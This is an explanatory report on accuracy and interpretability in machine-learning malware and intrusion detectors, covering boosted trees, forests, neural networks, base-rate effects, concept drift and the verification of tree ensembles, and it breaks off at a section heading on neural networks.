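# Accuracy and interpretability in machine-learning models used for security decisions

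## How learned detectors decide, and what it means to understand one

A learned detector is a program that labels a file, a network connection, an account or a piece of source code as malicious or benign, using a rule that a training algorithm derived from labelled examples. Older methods use rules that people write, such as signatures, which match known patterns of bytes. Signatures work well against malware that an analyst has already examined but poorly against new variants. Commercial products combine the two methods. *Malicious File*, a guide by the security company Elastic to its own alerts, describes signatures working alongside models that the company trains on hundreds of millions of executables and updates about once a month.

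Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow how they reach a decision by reading the model, even with access to every parameter. Kaspersky's *How AI helps to protect endpoints* describes scanners that compute thousands of features for each object and pass them through large collections of decision trees. An interpretable model is one that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. Kaspersky's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* lists interpretability as a requirement for the company's models, along with a low false-positive rate and robustness against attackers, but it is unclear whether one model can meet all three requirements.

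### From a file to a verdict

To assess a Windows program that arrives as an email attachment, a model needs the program converted into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, which a separate piece of code computes. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) fully documents one such list, of 2,568 numbers, as part of a public dataset of 3.2 million files. The list covers the file's size, its entropy (how random its bytes look, which is high for compressed or encrypted content), the frequency of each byte value and the entries of the headers that tell Windows how to load the program. It also covers 76 strings or string patterns, details of the digital signature, and 88 kinds of warning or error from the software that parses the file, because many malicious files do not parse cleanly.

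All of this is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does, such as the system calls it makes. This takes considerably more time and computing (Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis*).

Training also needs labels, which the dataset takes from other scanners. Joyce and colleagues selected files on the day they first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products, and retrieved the scan results again at least 90 days later. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns to predict the consensus of antivirus products at least 90 days after a file first appears.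 The ambiguous files are missing from both the training and test sets, although a live scanner still has to classify them.

The trained model turns the 2,568 numbers into a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.93. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags a file, and the right choice depends on what happens to flagged files. The textbook *Malware Data Science* (No Starch Press) gives the usual reasoning: a team that inspects suspicious files by hand can tolerate more false alarms, while software that blocks programs from running must keep them rare because each one disrupts a user's work.

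Elastic's product lets customers make these choices. It has three threshold settings (normal, conservative and aggressive), and Elastic warns that changing the default moves the error rates outside the range for which it optimised the model. Before alerting or blocking, the software also checks a cloud service to see whether the file is a known false positive. If it isn't, the default "Prevent" mode raises an alert and stops the file from running, while "Detect" mode only raises an alert, which somebody must analyse.

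Larger systems chain several models together. Microsoft's Defender Antivirus runs lightweight models on the device, which return a verdict within milliseconds. When the device meets an unknown threat, it sends a description of the file, or the file itself, to models in the cloud. Some of these combine the outputs of many specialised models, and others are deep neural networks that examine the file's full contents while the device holds it back. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) lists some items from one such description in a real case: file name, size, entropy, number of sections and partial hashes. Explaining why the system blocked an attachment may therefore mean explaining several models.

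For network traffic, the unit is usually the flow, a group of packets that share source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes features such as packet counts, total bytes, packet sizes, direction and the time between packets, most of which remain available when the content is encrypted. These numbers also depend on the measuring equipment. If packets arrive 100 microseconds apart and the clock resolves only milliseconds, the gaps are recorded as zero. If a probe keeps one packet in N to reduce its load, the recorded gaps grow and very short flows can be missed entirely. Detectors for source code generally split a snippet into tokens (names, operators, brackets), map each token to numbers and feed the sequence to a neural network, which labels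 the snippet vulnerable or safe.

### Four kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and flags the item if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0.

In a linear model, a positive weight pushes the result towards "malicious" and a negative weight pushes it towards "benign". A decision tree instead applies a series of tests, such as whether the file carries a signature or whether its entropy is above some value. Each result determines the next test until the path ends in a leaf, which holds a label or a score.

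A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees by adding them or taking a vote. The baseline detector that Joyce and colleagues trained uses gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each reduces the errors left by those before it. It has 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each, or as many as 32,000 leaves in total. Every file lands in one leaf per tree, and the detector computes its score from the sum of those 500 leaf values. Each step is easy to follow, but the sum is harder to understand.

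A neural network passes the features through layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, often max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. The arithmetic is no harder than in a linear model, but the quantities in the middle layers have no names and may not correspond to anything an analyst would recognise.

### Counting errors

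Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both but never reduces either. An analyst reviewing alerts also cares about precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious. Precision depends on how common malicious items are.

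Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, with a detector that has a 95% detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. It catches 950 malicious files. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 benign ones, which makes 999 false alarms. Precision is 950 / (950 + 999), or about 49%, so slightly more than half of the alerts are wrong. In general, with base rate π (the share of items that are malicious), detection rate T and false-positive rate F,

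precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, F dominates. The table keeps detection at 95% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

Neglecting this arithmetic is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson warned designers of intrusion detectors about in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Living off the land* means attacking a computer with the tools already installed on it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for such commands produced far more false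 positives than its developers expected because of the base rate. The developers advised against tightening the model further because they considered missed attacks worse than extra alerts. That choice is defensible if there are analysts to read the alerts.

The share of files that are malicious also matters when reading published results. Joyce and colleagues trained their baseline on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12, so it did not train on malware from the test period. The baseline detected 94.48% of malicious files at a 1% false-positive rate. Half of the 606,000 test files are malicious, so about 99% of its alerts on that set would be correct. In the million-file stream above, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of just under 9%. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need false-positive rates below 0.1%.

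A comparison of two detectors therefore means little unless both run at the same false-positive rate, and that rate should be one a defender could tolerate. Lowering the threshold can always raise the detection rate. The popular measure AUC (area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate) averages over all thresholds, including those that would produce more false alarms than any security team could handle. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend looking at the curve only up to a tractable false-positive rate. Two models can have the same detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate and very different ones at 0.1%. Small datasets can't settle a comparison at such low rates, because 0.1% of 2,000 benign test files is only two files.

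### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers agree much less about how to measure understanding. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word, and that its meaning varied from paper to paper. Three meanings matter for detectors, and a model can satisfy one but not another.

By the strictest standard, a person must be able to simulate the model, that is, take a file's features and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Size matters more than the type of model, so a linear model with six weights meets this standard but one with 2,568 does not. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists or trees are inherently interpretable, since a deep tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. Even in an enormous tree, the path that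 one file takes may be short, so an analyst can follow a single decision without knowing how the tree treats other files. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A looser sense, which Lipton calls decomposability, requires only that a person can understand each part of the model separately, including what each feature contributes to the score. A long linear model may meet this requirement, but only if its features mean something, and engineered features often do not. The EMBER2024 feature list, for example, hashes the entries of one header into numbered slots, so unrelated entries can share a slot. An analyst can see the weight on such a slot but learns almost nothing from it. A feature's contribution also depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton's example is the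 association between flu risk and vaccination, which may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

Interpretability can also be defined computationally, without reference to a human reader. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given kind of question, if a computer needs less effort to answer that question about its decisions. One such question is whether a subset of an item's features is a sufficient reason for its label, meaning that the label stays the same however the other features change. For a single decision tree, a computer can check this in polynomial time, which means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues,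 2025) reports that the same check is coNP-complete for tree ensembles, so under standard assumptions no algorithm is fast in every case. The check remains hard even if each tree is tiny, but it becomes easier when the ensemble has only a few trees.

This definition is exact, and it supports the common view that single trees are easier to explain than ensembles. It also gives results that few people would have guessed. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear model but NP-complete for a decision tree. Counting how many inputs with certain fixed values receive a given label is easy for the tree but hard for the linear model. Explaining an ensemble of just two linear models is intractable, even though each is readable on its own. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and their definition is probably best taken as a measure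 of what software can explain with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Reading, explaining and proving

An analyst who reads an interpretable model is reading the computation that produces the score. A post hoc explanation is a separate account that another method produces after training. For example, it might list high entropy and a missing signature as the main reasons the attachment scored 0.93. Fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model does, matters because an explanation can be wrong about the model, and a convincing one with low fidelity is arguably worse than none.

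Verification proves that a model has a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas testing checks only a sample. For example, a defender might want to know that nobody can make the detector miss a flagged file by appending harmless strings to it. Ten thousand successful tests do not prove this, and an attacker needs only one file that gets through. Some explanations also require verification. A sufficient reason explains one decision with a rule that must hold for every possible input sharing the listed values, so checking it is a small verification task. A proof covers only the stated property, so a verified detector can still be wrong about malware in other ways.

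A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the security problem, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Arp and colleagues give an invented example: if most attacks in a dataset come from one network region, an intrusion detector may learn to recognise that range of addresses instead of signs of attack. It would then score well on any test set from the same collection but fail when the attacker moved to another region. An analyst would notice a large weight on the address in a short linear model, but might miss the same dependence if it were spread over 500 trees. Verification would expose it only if somebody had thought to check whether the score depends on the address. Arp and colleagues judged the problem present in 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. In some others they could not tell, because nobody had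 tried to explain the model's decisions.

The rest of the evidence therefore needs to show how much detection a defender loses by insisting on a model that people can read, or one with properties that they can check. Some researchers dispute that there must be any loss. Any comparison has to test the models on the same data and at the same low false-positive rate. In the stream of a million files, each percentage point of detection lost lets ten more malicious files through.

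## How boosting, forests and deep networks reach high detection rates

Few properties of a file prove on their own that it is malware. A missing digital signature is weak evidence because many legitimate programs have none, and high entropy is weak evidence because installers contain compressed data. Gradient boosting, random forests and deep networks reach high detection rates by combining many such signals, including some that matter only alongside others, but combining them this way also makes the models hard to interpret.

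### Two rounds of boosting by hand

Gradient boosting first gives every file the same score, such as the share of malware in the training set. It then subtracts each file's score from its label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) to get a residual, fits a small tree to the residuals, and adds a scaled-down copy of the tree's output to the scores. It repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The update is

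Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x),

where Fₘ(x) is the score of file x after m rounds, hₘ is the tree fitted to the residuals yᵢ − Fₘ₋₁(xᵢ), and η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that limits the effect of any one tree.

This example uses six invented files with two features each. Every tree has one test and two leaves, and each leaf outputs the mean residual of the files that land in it. The learning rate is 0.8, much higher than usual, so that two rounds make a visible difference.

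| File | Signed | Entropy | Label | Start | Residual | After round 1 | Residual | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, packed trojan | no | high | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.78 |
| B, packed trojan | no | high | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.78 |
| C, plain downloader | no | low | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.54 |
| D, installer | yes | high | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
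| E, installer | yes | high | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| F, hobbyist's tool | no | low | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.54 |

In round 1, splitting on entropy doesn't reduce the error. Half of the files in both the high-entropy and low-entropy leaves are malicious, so the residuals in each leaf cancel to zero. The algorithm splits on the signature instead, because the unsigned files A, B, C and F have a mean residual of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.25, and the signed files have a mean of −0.5. The predictions become 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.7 for unsigned files and 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1 for signed files.

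Entropy becomes useful in round 2. The new residuals average (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 4 = 0.1 for high-entropy files and (0.3 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.2 for low-entropy ones. Splitting on entropy reduces the squared error four times as much as splitting on the signature again. Predictions rise by 0.08 for high-entropy files and fall by 0.16 for low-entropy ones.

After round 1, any threshold low enough to flag the trojans also flags the hobbyist's tool. After round 2, a threshold of 0.6 catches both trojans without a false alarm, although it misses the downloader. A feature that was useless on its own made it possible to detect the trojans at a low false-positive rate. Files C and F have identical features, so further rounds could not separate them. That would require more features, which is one reason real feature lists have thousands of entries.

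Real boosting software usually treats F as log-odds, converts it to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−F) and uses y − p as the residual. It also takes smaller steps and uses deeper trees than the toy model. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) uses a learning rate of 0.1 and trees up to six tests deep to detect network attacks. Depth matters because one-test trees can only add the separate effects of each feature. In the toy model, high entropy adds 0.08 whether or not a file carries a signature. A second test for high entropy, placed under the "unsigned" branch, could raise the score of unsigned files alone. This is called a feature interaction. In a tree six tests deep, a leaf can depend on six features.

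The toy detector's score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.2 if the file is unsigned or falls by 0.4 if it is signed, then rises by 0.08 for high entropy or falls by 0.16 for low. With hundreds of rounds and dozens of leaves in each, the same kind of formula becomes too long for anyone to take in. Elastic's *Opening the machine learning black box with model interpretability* describes an attempt to show how each of 2,351 features contributed to one file's score. The developers judged the display too cluttered to use, so they summed the contributions within eight groups instead.

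### Averaging trees in a forest

A random forest also combines trees, but trains them independently. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training files, and at each split the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The forest then averages the trees' outputs or takes a majority vote.

Averaging helps because a single deep tree is unstable. If a few training files change, an early test may change, and with it everything further down. Suppose each tree's output has variance σ² across different training samples, and any two trees have correlation ρ. The average of B trees then has variance

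ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B.

With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.3 and 100 trees, the forest's variance is 0.307, less than a third of the variance of one tree. Using 1,000 trees would lower it only to 0.3007. Beyond a certain size, reducing the variance further therefore depends mainly on making the trees less alike, which is the purpose of the random sampling.

Averaging the trees in a forest cannot remove an error that most of them share. Boosting can reduce such errors because each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A forest is no easier to interpret than a boosted model, since its trees are typically deep and its output depends on all of them.

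### Learning features from raw bytes

Deep networks can learn their own features, whereas trees need someone to design them. The standard example in malware detection is MalConv, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that takes up to 2,000,000 bytes of a file. Byte values are codes rather than quantities, so the network first replaces each byte with eight numbers from a table. Filters then compute weighted sums over windows of about 500 bytes, and a parallel set of filters scales each result by a number between 0 and 1. The network keeps only the largest scaled result for each filter across the file, and its last layers combine these maxima into a score.

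Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts the table, the filters and the final weights together to reduce the error on labelled files. Nobody specifies headers, strings or signatures, because the filter responses replace the hand-made feature list, but these responses have no names. A network for traffic can work the same way on the bytes of a flow's packets or the sequence of their sizes and timings.

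Many neural detectors use hand-made features, often a list of which permissions or system calls a program contains. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that the first layer of such a network adds up one learned vector for each feature present, much as a linear model adds up one weight per feature. The later layers model interactions between features. Because the first layer sums the evidence, an attacker can add harmless features until they outweigh the malicious ones.

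### Boosted trees against deep networks

Anderson and Roth (2018) released EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows files, and used it to compare boosted trees with MalConv. The training set held 300,000 malicious, 300,000 benign and 300,000 unlabelled files. They trained both models on the labelled files. The 200,000 test files, half of them malicious, came from the last two months of 2017 and were newer than the training files.

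| | Boosted trees | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,351 features | raw bytes |
| Parameters | under 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Training time | 3 hours, after 20 hours of computing features | 10 days on two graphics processors |
| Detection at 0.1% false positives | 92.99% | 92.2% |
| Detection at 1% false positives | 98.2% | 97.3% |

The boosted trees, with default settings and 100 trees, had a higher detection rate, but by less than one percentage point at either false-positive rate. Anderson and Roth acknowledged that the dataset was also fairly easy, because a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it.

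The baseline for the 2024 edition detects less malware, 94.48% at a 1% false-positive rate, probably because that edition labels malware less strictly and covers six file formats. Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had detected at first. They mixed these with the benign test files and measured the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of malicious files in this test. The boosted trees scored 0.57. They scored 0.90 on 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training set, even though malware made up a smaller share of that test. Evasive files are a bigger problem for this detector than new families. All 14 of their published baselines are boosted trees, so the results don't show how deep networks would compare.

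In a much broader comparison, Ponte and colleagues trained and tested 30 Windows detectors using the same 749,986 files from 2017 or earlier, split randomly into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They set thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate, except for a group of detectors with robustness guarantees, whose thresholds they could not adjust. They measured F1, which combines precision P and detection rate T as 2PT / (P + T) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

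Boosted trees and MalConv both scored 0.99. Three other networks scored 0.97 or 0.98, and one scored 0.78. At a stricter threshold, with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the boosted trees were almost perfect and no network matched them. The networks were faster. The published speed scores imply roughly 0.02 seconds per file for MalConv on an ordinary processor and 0.14 seconds for the boosted trees, because the features have to be extracted first. The trees are quicker to retrain, taking four minutes once the features existed.

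The benchmark leaves out transformers, the architecture behind large language models, because training them takes too much memory. Ponte and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers detected malware about as well as networks like MalConv but took more than six times as long per file. Their conclusion that hand-made features still work better therefore applies to convolutional networks trained on about 600,000 files. A large vendor could train a network on hundreds of millions of files, and the results might be different.

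For network traffic, Vela and Pellicer compared three models on CICIDS2017, a public collection of benign flows and labelled attacks. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, reached an F1 of 0.97 averaged over the benign and malicious classes, compared with 0.95 for a random forest and 0.92 for a support vector machine. An average F1 does not determine the false-positive rate, and the comparison included no deep network. A flow record is already a short row of meaningful numbers, so a deep network probably has fewer useful features left to learn from it than from two million raw bytes.

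These scores may not hold for files from another source. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) compared four tree-based methods on the features from the second EMBER release and found boosting the most reliable. Its detectors nevertheless performed much worse on ERMDS, a dataset not used in training. Adding ERMDS made the training data more varied, but the detectors then performed worse on a third dataset.

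### Testing in order of time

A random split, like the one used in the comparison where MalConv and boosted trees tied, puts files from every period in both the training and test sets. Malware comes in families of close variants, so the test set contains variants of the training files. A deployed detector lacks this advantage because attackers keep producing families that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers call this gradual change "concept drift".

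Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can tell the classes apart by their age, for instance by which version of a system function they call.
- The share of malware in the test set must match the share in actual use, because a higher share raises precision and therefore F1.

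To summarise a detector's decline in one number, they compute F1 for each month and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2,

where P(k) is the F1 in month k, N is the number of months and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6.

Kan and colleagues applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They compared Drebin, a linear model, with DeepDrebin, a neural network. Both use the same 10,000 features, such as permissions and system calls. The first row below gives F1 from ten-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the apps into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The remaining rows give AUT for detectors trained on apps from 2014 and never updated.

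| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Both detectors lose about 40% of their cross-validated score, and the neural network has no lasting advantage. The original version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2018), named deep learning as the approach most robust to time, based on only two test years in which the neural network scored 0.64 and the linear model 0.58. Kan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that version, withdrew the claim after adding two more test years.

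Over four years, DeepDrebin, the neural network, missed about as many malicious apps as Drebin (13,180 versus 13,251) but raised more false alarms (4,711 versus 3,201). With roughly 180,000 benign apps in the test period, the false-positive rates were about 2.6% for DeepDrebin and a little under 2% for Drebin.

Retraining recovers much of the loss. When Kan and colleagues retrained both detectors every month on all new apps with correct labels, the four-year AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. This required 201,490 labels, which is unrealistic if analysts must examine apps by hand. Labelling only the 1% of apps each detector was least certain about required 1,993 labels and achieved nearly half of the improvement, with scores of 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin. DeepDrebin's small lead with full retraining is the best result for deep learning in this study, but with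 1% labelling Drebin led by 0.72 to 0.66 over the first two years.

Windows detectors seem to age more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained boosted trees on EMBER files from the first three months of 2017, tested them on the following 21 months, and measured an AUT of 0.80. Much of the decline came in January 2018, for which the dataset's curators had deliberately included more elusive malware, so the decline was not due to time alone. A random forest that detects malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but over only ten weeks.

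Boosted trees and MalConv tied at 0.99 in Ponte and colleagues' benchmark when the data was split randomly. When the researchers ran the same detectors on 125,921 newer programs, dated between January 2019 and April 2022, boosted trees fell to 0.78 and MalConv fell to 0.52. Among the ordinary networks, the one that declined least scored 0.70 and was also the smallest, with about 18,000 parameters. An image-recognition network with 11 million parameters scored 0.52.

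Several effects probably contribute to that gap. The newer programs come from a different collection, so the source changed along with the date. Ponte and colleagues dated the programs by timestamps inside the files, which malware authors can forge. The best detectors' scores also rose and fell from one period to the next, whereas one would expect a steady decline if age were the only cause. However, the study tested every detector on the same files, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the drop.

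Simple static features thus hold up well against learned ones. Herzog and colleagues go further, saying that detectors that treat a program as an unordered set of extracted features are still state of the art under drift. Their support is not fully independent, because two of the three researchers also worked on *TESSERACT* and their own experiments cover only Android.

A detector with a fixed feature list ignores strings that first appear after training, but its coverage of new apps can stay almost the same. In a set of 224,965 Google Play apps, Herzog and colleagues found that 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year. Yet the list of 10,000 features covered a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period. Many of the new strings are probably names and addresses specific to one app, while permissions and common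 system calls recur. Ponte and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in Windows programs, whose headers and lists of imported functions are likely to change less than their code and data. If so, much of a detector's durability comes from its features and not from the model that combines them. That would also explain why a linear model and a neural network with the same features aged almost identically.

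## Why tree ensembles and neural networks are hard to verify

In the time-ordered tests, the detectors' scores fell as the files changed. A proof about every possible file would still hold after such changes, but there is no formal statement of the property that would be most useful to prove for malware.

A programmer can specify exactly what a sorting routine must do, which is to return the same items in ascending order. A malware detector should flag a file if and only if the file is malicious, but nobody can write "malicious" as a formula over the file's features. Developers train a model because they don't have that formula. For a given feature list, it may not exist. In the boosting example, a malicious downloader and a hobbyist's harmless tool had identical features, so no function of those features labels both correctly.

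Defenders can therefore verify only partial properties, which a good detector should have but which don't guarantee that a detector is good. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen, Liao and colleagues derive such properties from what attackers can do easily, then train detectors to satisfy them. One example is cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. These pages often run many background threads, so a page with more threads should never receive a lower score, all else being equal. A detector that gives every page the same score also satisfies this property, even though it is useless for finding cryptojacking.

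### Local and global properties

Most research on verification concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change its label. If c(x) is the label of an item with features x, the detector is locally robust at x when

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, c(x′) = c(x).

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest change considered. Under the maximum norm, a common choice, every feature may change by up to ε at the same time. Since the statement concerns a single x, researchers usually report the share of test items for which it holds.

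A global property covers all possible inputs. Monotonicity in feature j, the property in the cryptojacking example, is

for all x and x′ that differ only in feature j, if x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ then F(x′) ≥ F(x),

where F(x) is the score. Chen and colleagues also define stability, which requires |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ k for all x and x′ that differ only in feature j. It suits features that an attacker can set to any value for almost nothing, because it limits how much the attacker gains by doing so.

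A detector with continuous features cannot be locally robust at every possible input if it flags some items and passes others, because items on opposite sides of its decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Useful global properties therefore constrain the detector's scores, as monotonicity does, or allow it to abstain near the boundary.

A verifier might prove local robustness for 95% of the files in a test set. Chen and colleagues point out that this figure applies in deployment only if new files follow the same distribution as the test files, and malware does not. An attacker can also search outside the test set for a starting file where the property fails.

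Measured robustness can mislead even without drift. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) draw a small decision tree with two features and two test sets whose points lie close together. The tree classifies 70% of the first set both correctly and robustly, but only 40% of the second, because more of its points fall near a boundary. They propose a stricter measure, resilience, which also requires the label to withstand attack at every point in a neighbourhood around each test item. Resilience is 40% for both sets. It still covers only the area around the test data, so a high score would give no assurance about a new malware family with very different features.

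### Three small trees

A single decision tree is easy to verify. Each leaf covers the files that meet a set of conditions, such as "unsigned, entropy above 7, fewer than 20 imported functions". To prove that a tree flags every unsigned file with entropy above 7, a program lists the leaves that such a file can reach and checks that each one is labelled malicious. A tree with 31 leaves needs at most 31 checks, however many files are possible.

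In an ensemble, the score depends on the combination of leaves that a file reaches. A hundred trees with 31 leaves each have 31¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴⁹. The EMBER2024 baseline, with 500 trees of up to 64 leaves, could have as many as 10⁹⁰³. Many of these combinations are impossible because they require contradictory values, such as an entropy both below 5 and above 7, but a verifier cannot check every combination to rule those out.

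A detector made of three invented trees, each with a single test, is enough to show the problem. The trees test a file's entropy and the number of functions it imports from Windows libraries. The detector adds the three outputs and flags the file if the total is at least 0.

| Tree | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fewer than 20 imports? | −1 | +2 |
| B | fewer than 50 imports? | +2 | −1 |
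| C | entropy below 7? | −2 | +1 |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of leaves. Two are impossible, because A outputs −1 only below 20 imports and B outputs −1 only from 50 upwards. The other six give these totals:

| | 0–19 imports | 20–49 imports | 50 or more imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy 7 or more | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Entropy below 7 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

A defender might want to prove that the detector flags every file with entropy of 7 or more, whatever the file imports. The defender can prove this from the top row, because the lowest total there is 2.

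Such a table would be too large to write out for hundreds of trees, so a verifier might instead add up the lowest output of each tree. For high-entropy files that gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is too low to prove the property. The true score is never below this bound, but the bound combines two leaves that no file can reach together. The verifier must either return "unknown" or split the problem into cases. Splitting at 20 imports is enough here. Below 20, tree B always outputs +2 and the bound is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. At 20 or more, tree A always outputs +2 and the bound is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. Larger ensembles may need an enormous number of splits.

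The same detector is not monotone in the number of imports. A low-entropy file with 30 imports scores 2 and is caught, but the same file with 50 imports scores −1 and gets through. The file's author can therefore evade detection just by adding 20 unused imports.

### Why no method is fast for every ensemble

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every ensemble.

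The proof turns 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a question about trees. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Kantchelian and colleagues build a tree with three tests and four leaves for each clause. With 13 clauses, the leaf for "this clause is false" outputs −13 and the other three leaves output +1. A choice that satisfies every clause scores 13. Any other choice gets −13 from at least one tree and at most 12 from the rest, so its total is −1 or lower. The ensemble therefore has a positive score for some input exactly when the clauses have a solution. Because each tree is tiny, the difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

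Kantchelian and colleagues also give an exact method for finding the smallest change that alters an ensemble's label. They translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Solvers for such programs are a mature technology. Each test in the ensemble gets a variable that equals 1 if the answer is yes. For the three trees above, with variables a, b and c for the three tests, the score is

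F = 2 − 3a + 3b − 3c.

A file with fewer than 20 imports also has fewer than 50, so the program needs a further constraint, a ≤ b, which excludes the impossible combinations. For high-entropy files, c = 0, so F = 2 + 3(b − a) ≥ 2, which proves the property.

Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf. The leaf variables in a tree must add up to 1, and other constraints link each leaf to the results of the tests on its path. The solver then minimises the distance between the original and the altered input while requiring the score to cross the threshold. If it finds the minimum, no smaller change can succeed. The defender can add constraints for dependencies between features, for instance that exactly one of several file types applies. Without them, the solver may return values that no real file could produce.

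The method worked on ordinary ensembles of a useful size. Kantchelian and colleagues trained 1,000 boosted trees and a forest of 80 trees to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, and the solver found the smallest evading change for each of 100 test images. The changes were small, and both ensembles were easier to evade than any of the other models, including the linear ones. They then trained a hardened version of the boosted trees, adding altered images in every round. It made slightly fewer errors on the test set, but the solver's search for its smallest evading change had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. The hardened model was better at resisting changes to a few pixels but more sensitive to small changes spread over many pixels. The experiments did not use security data, although the method would apply to a malware detector with the same kind of trees.

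### Case splits in neural networks

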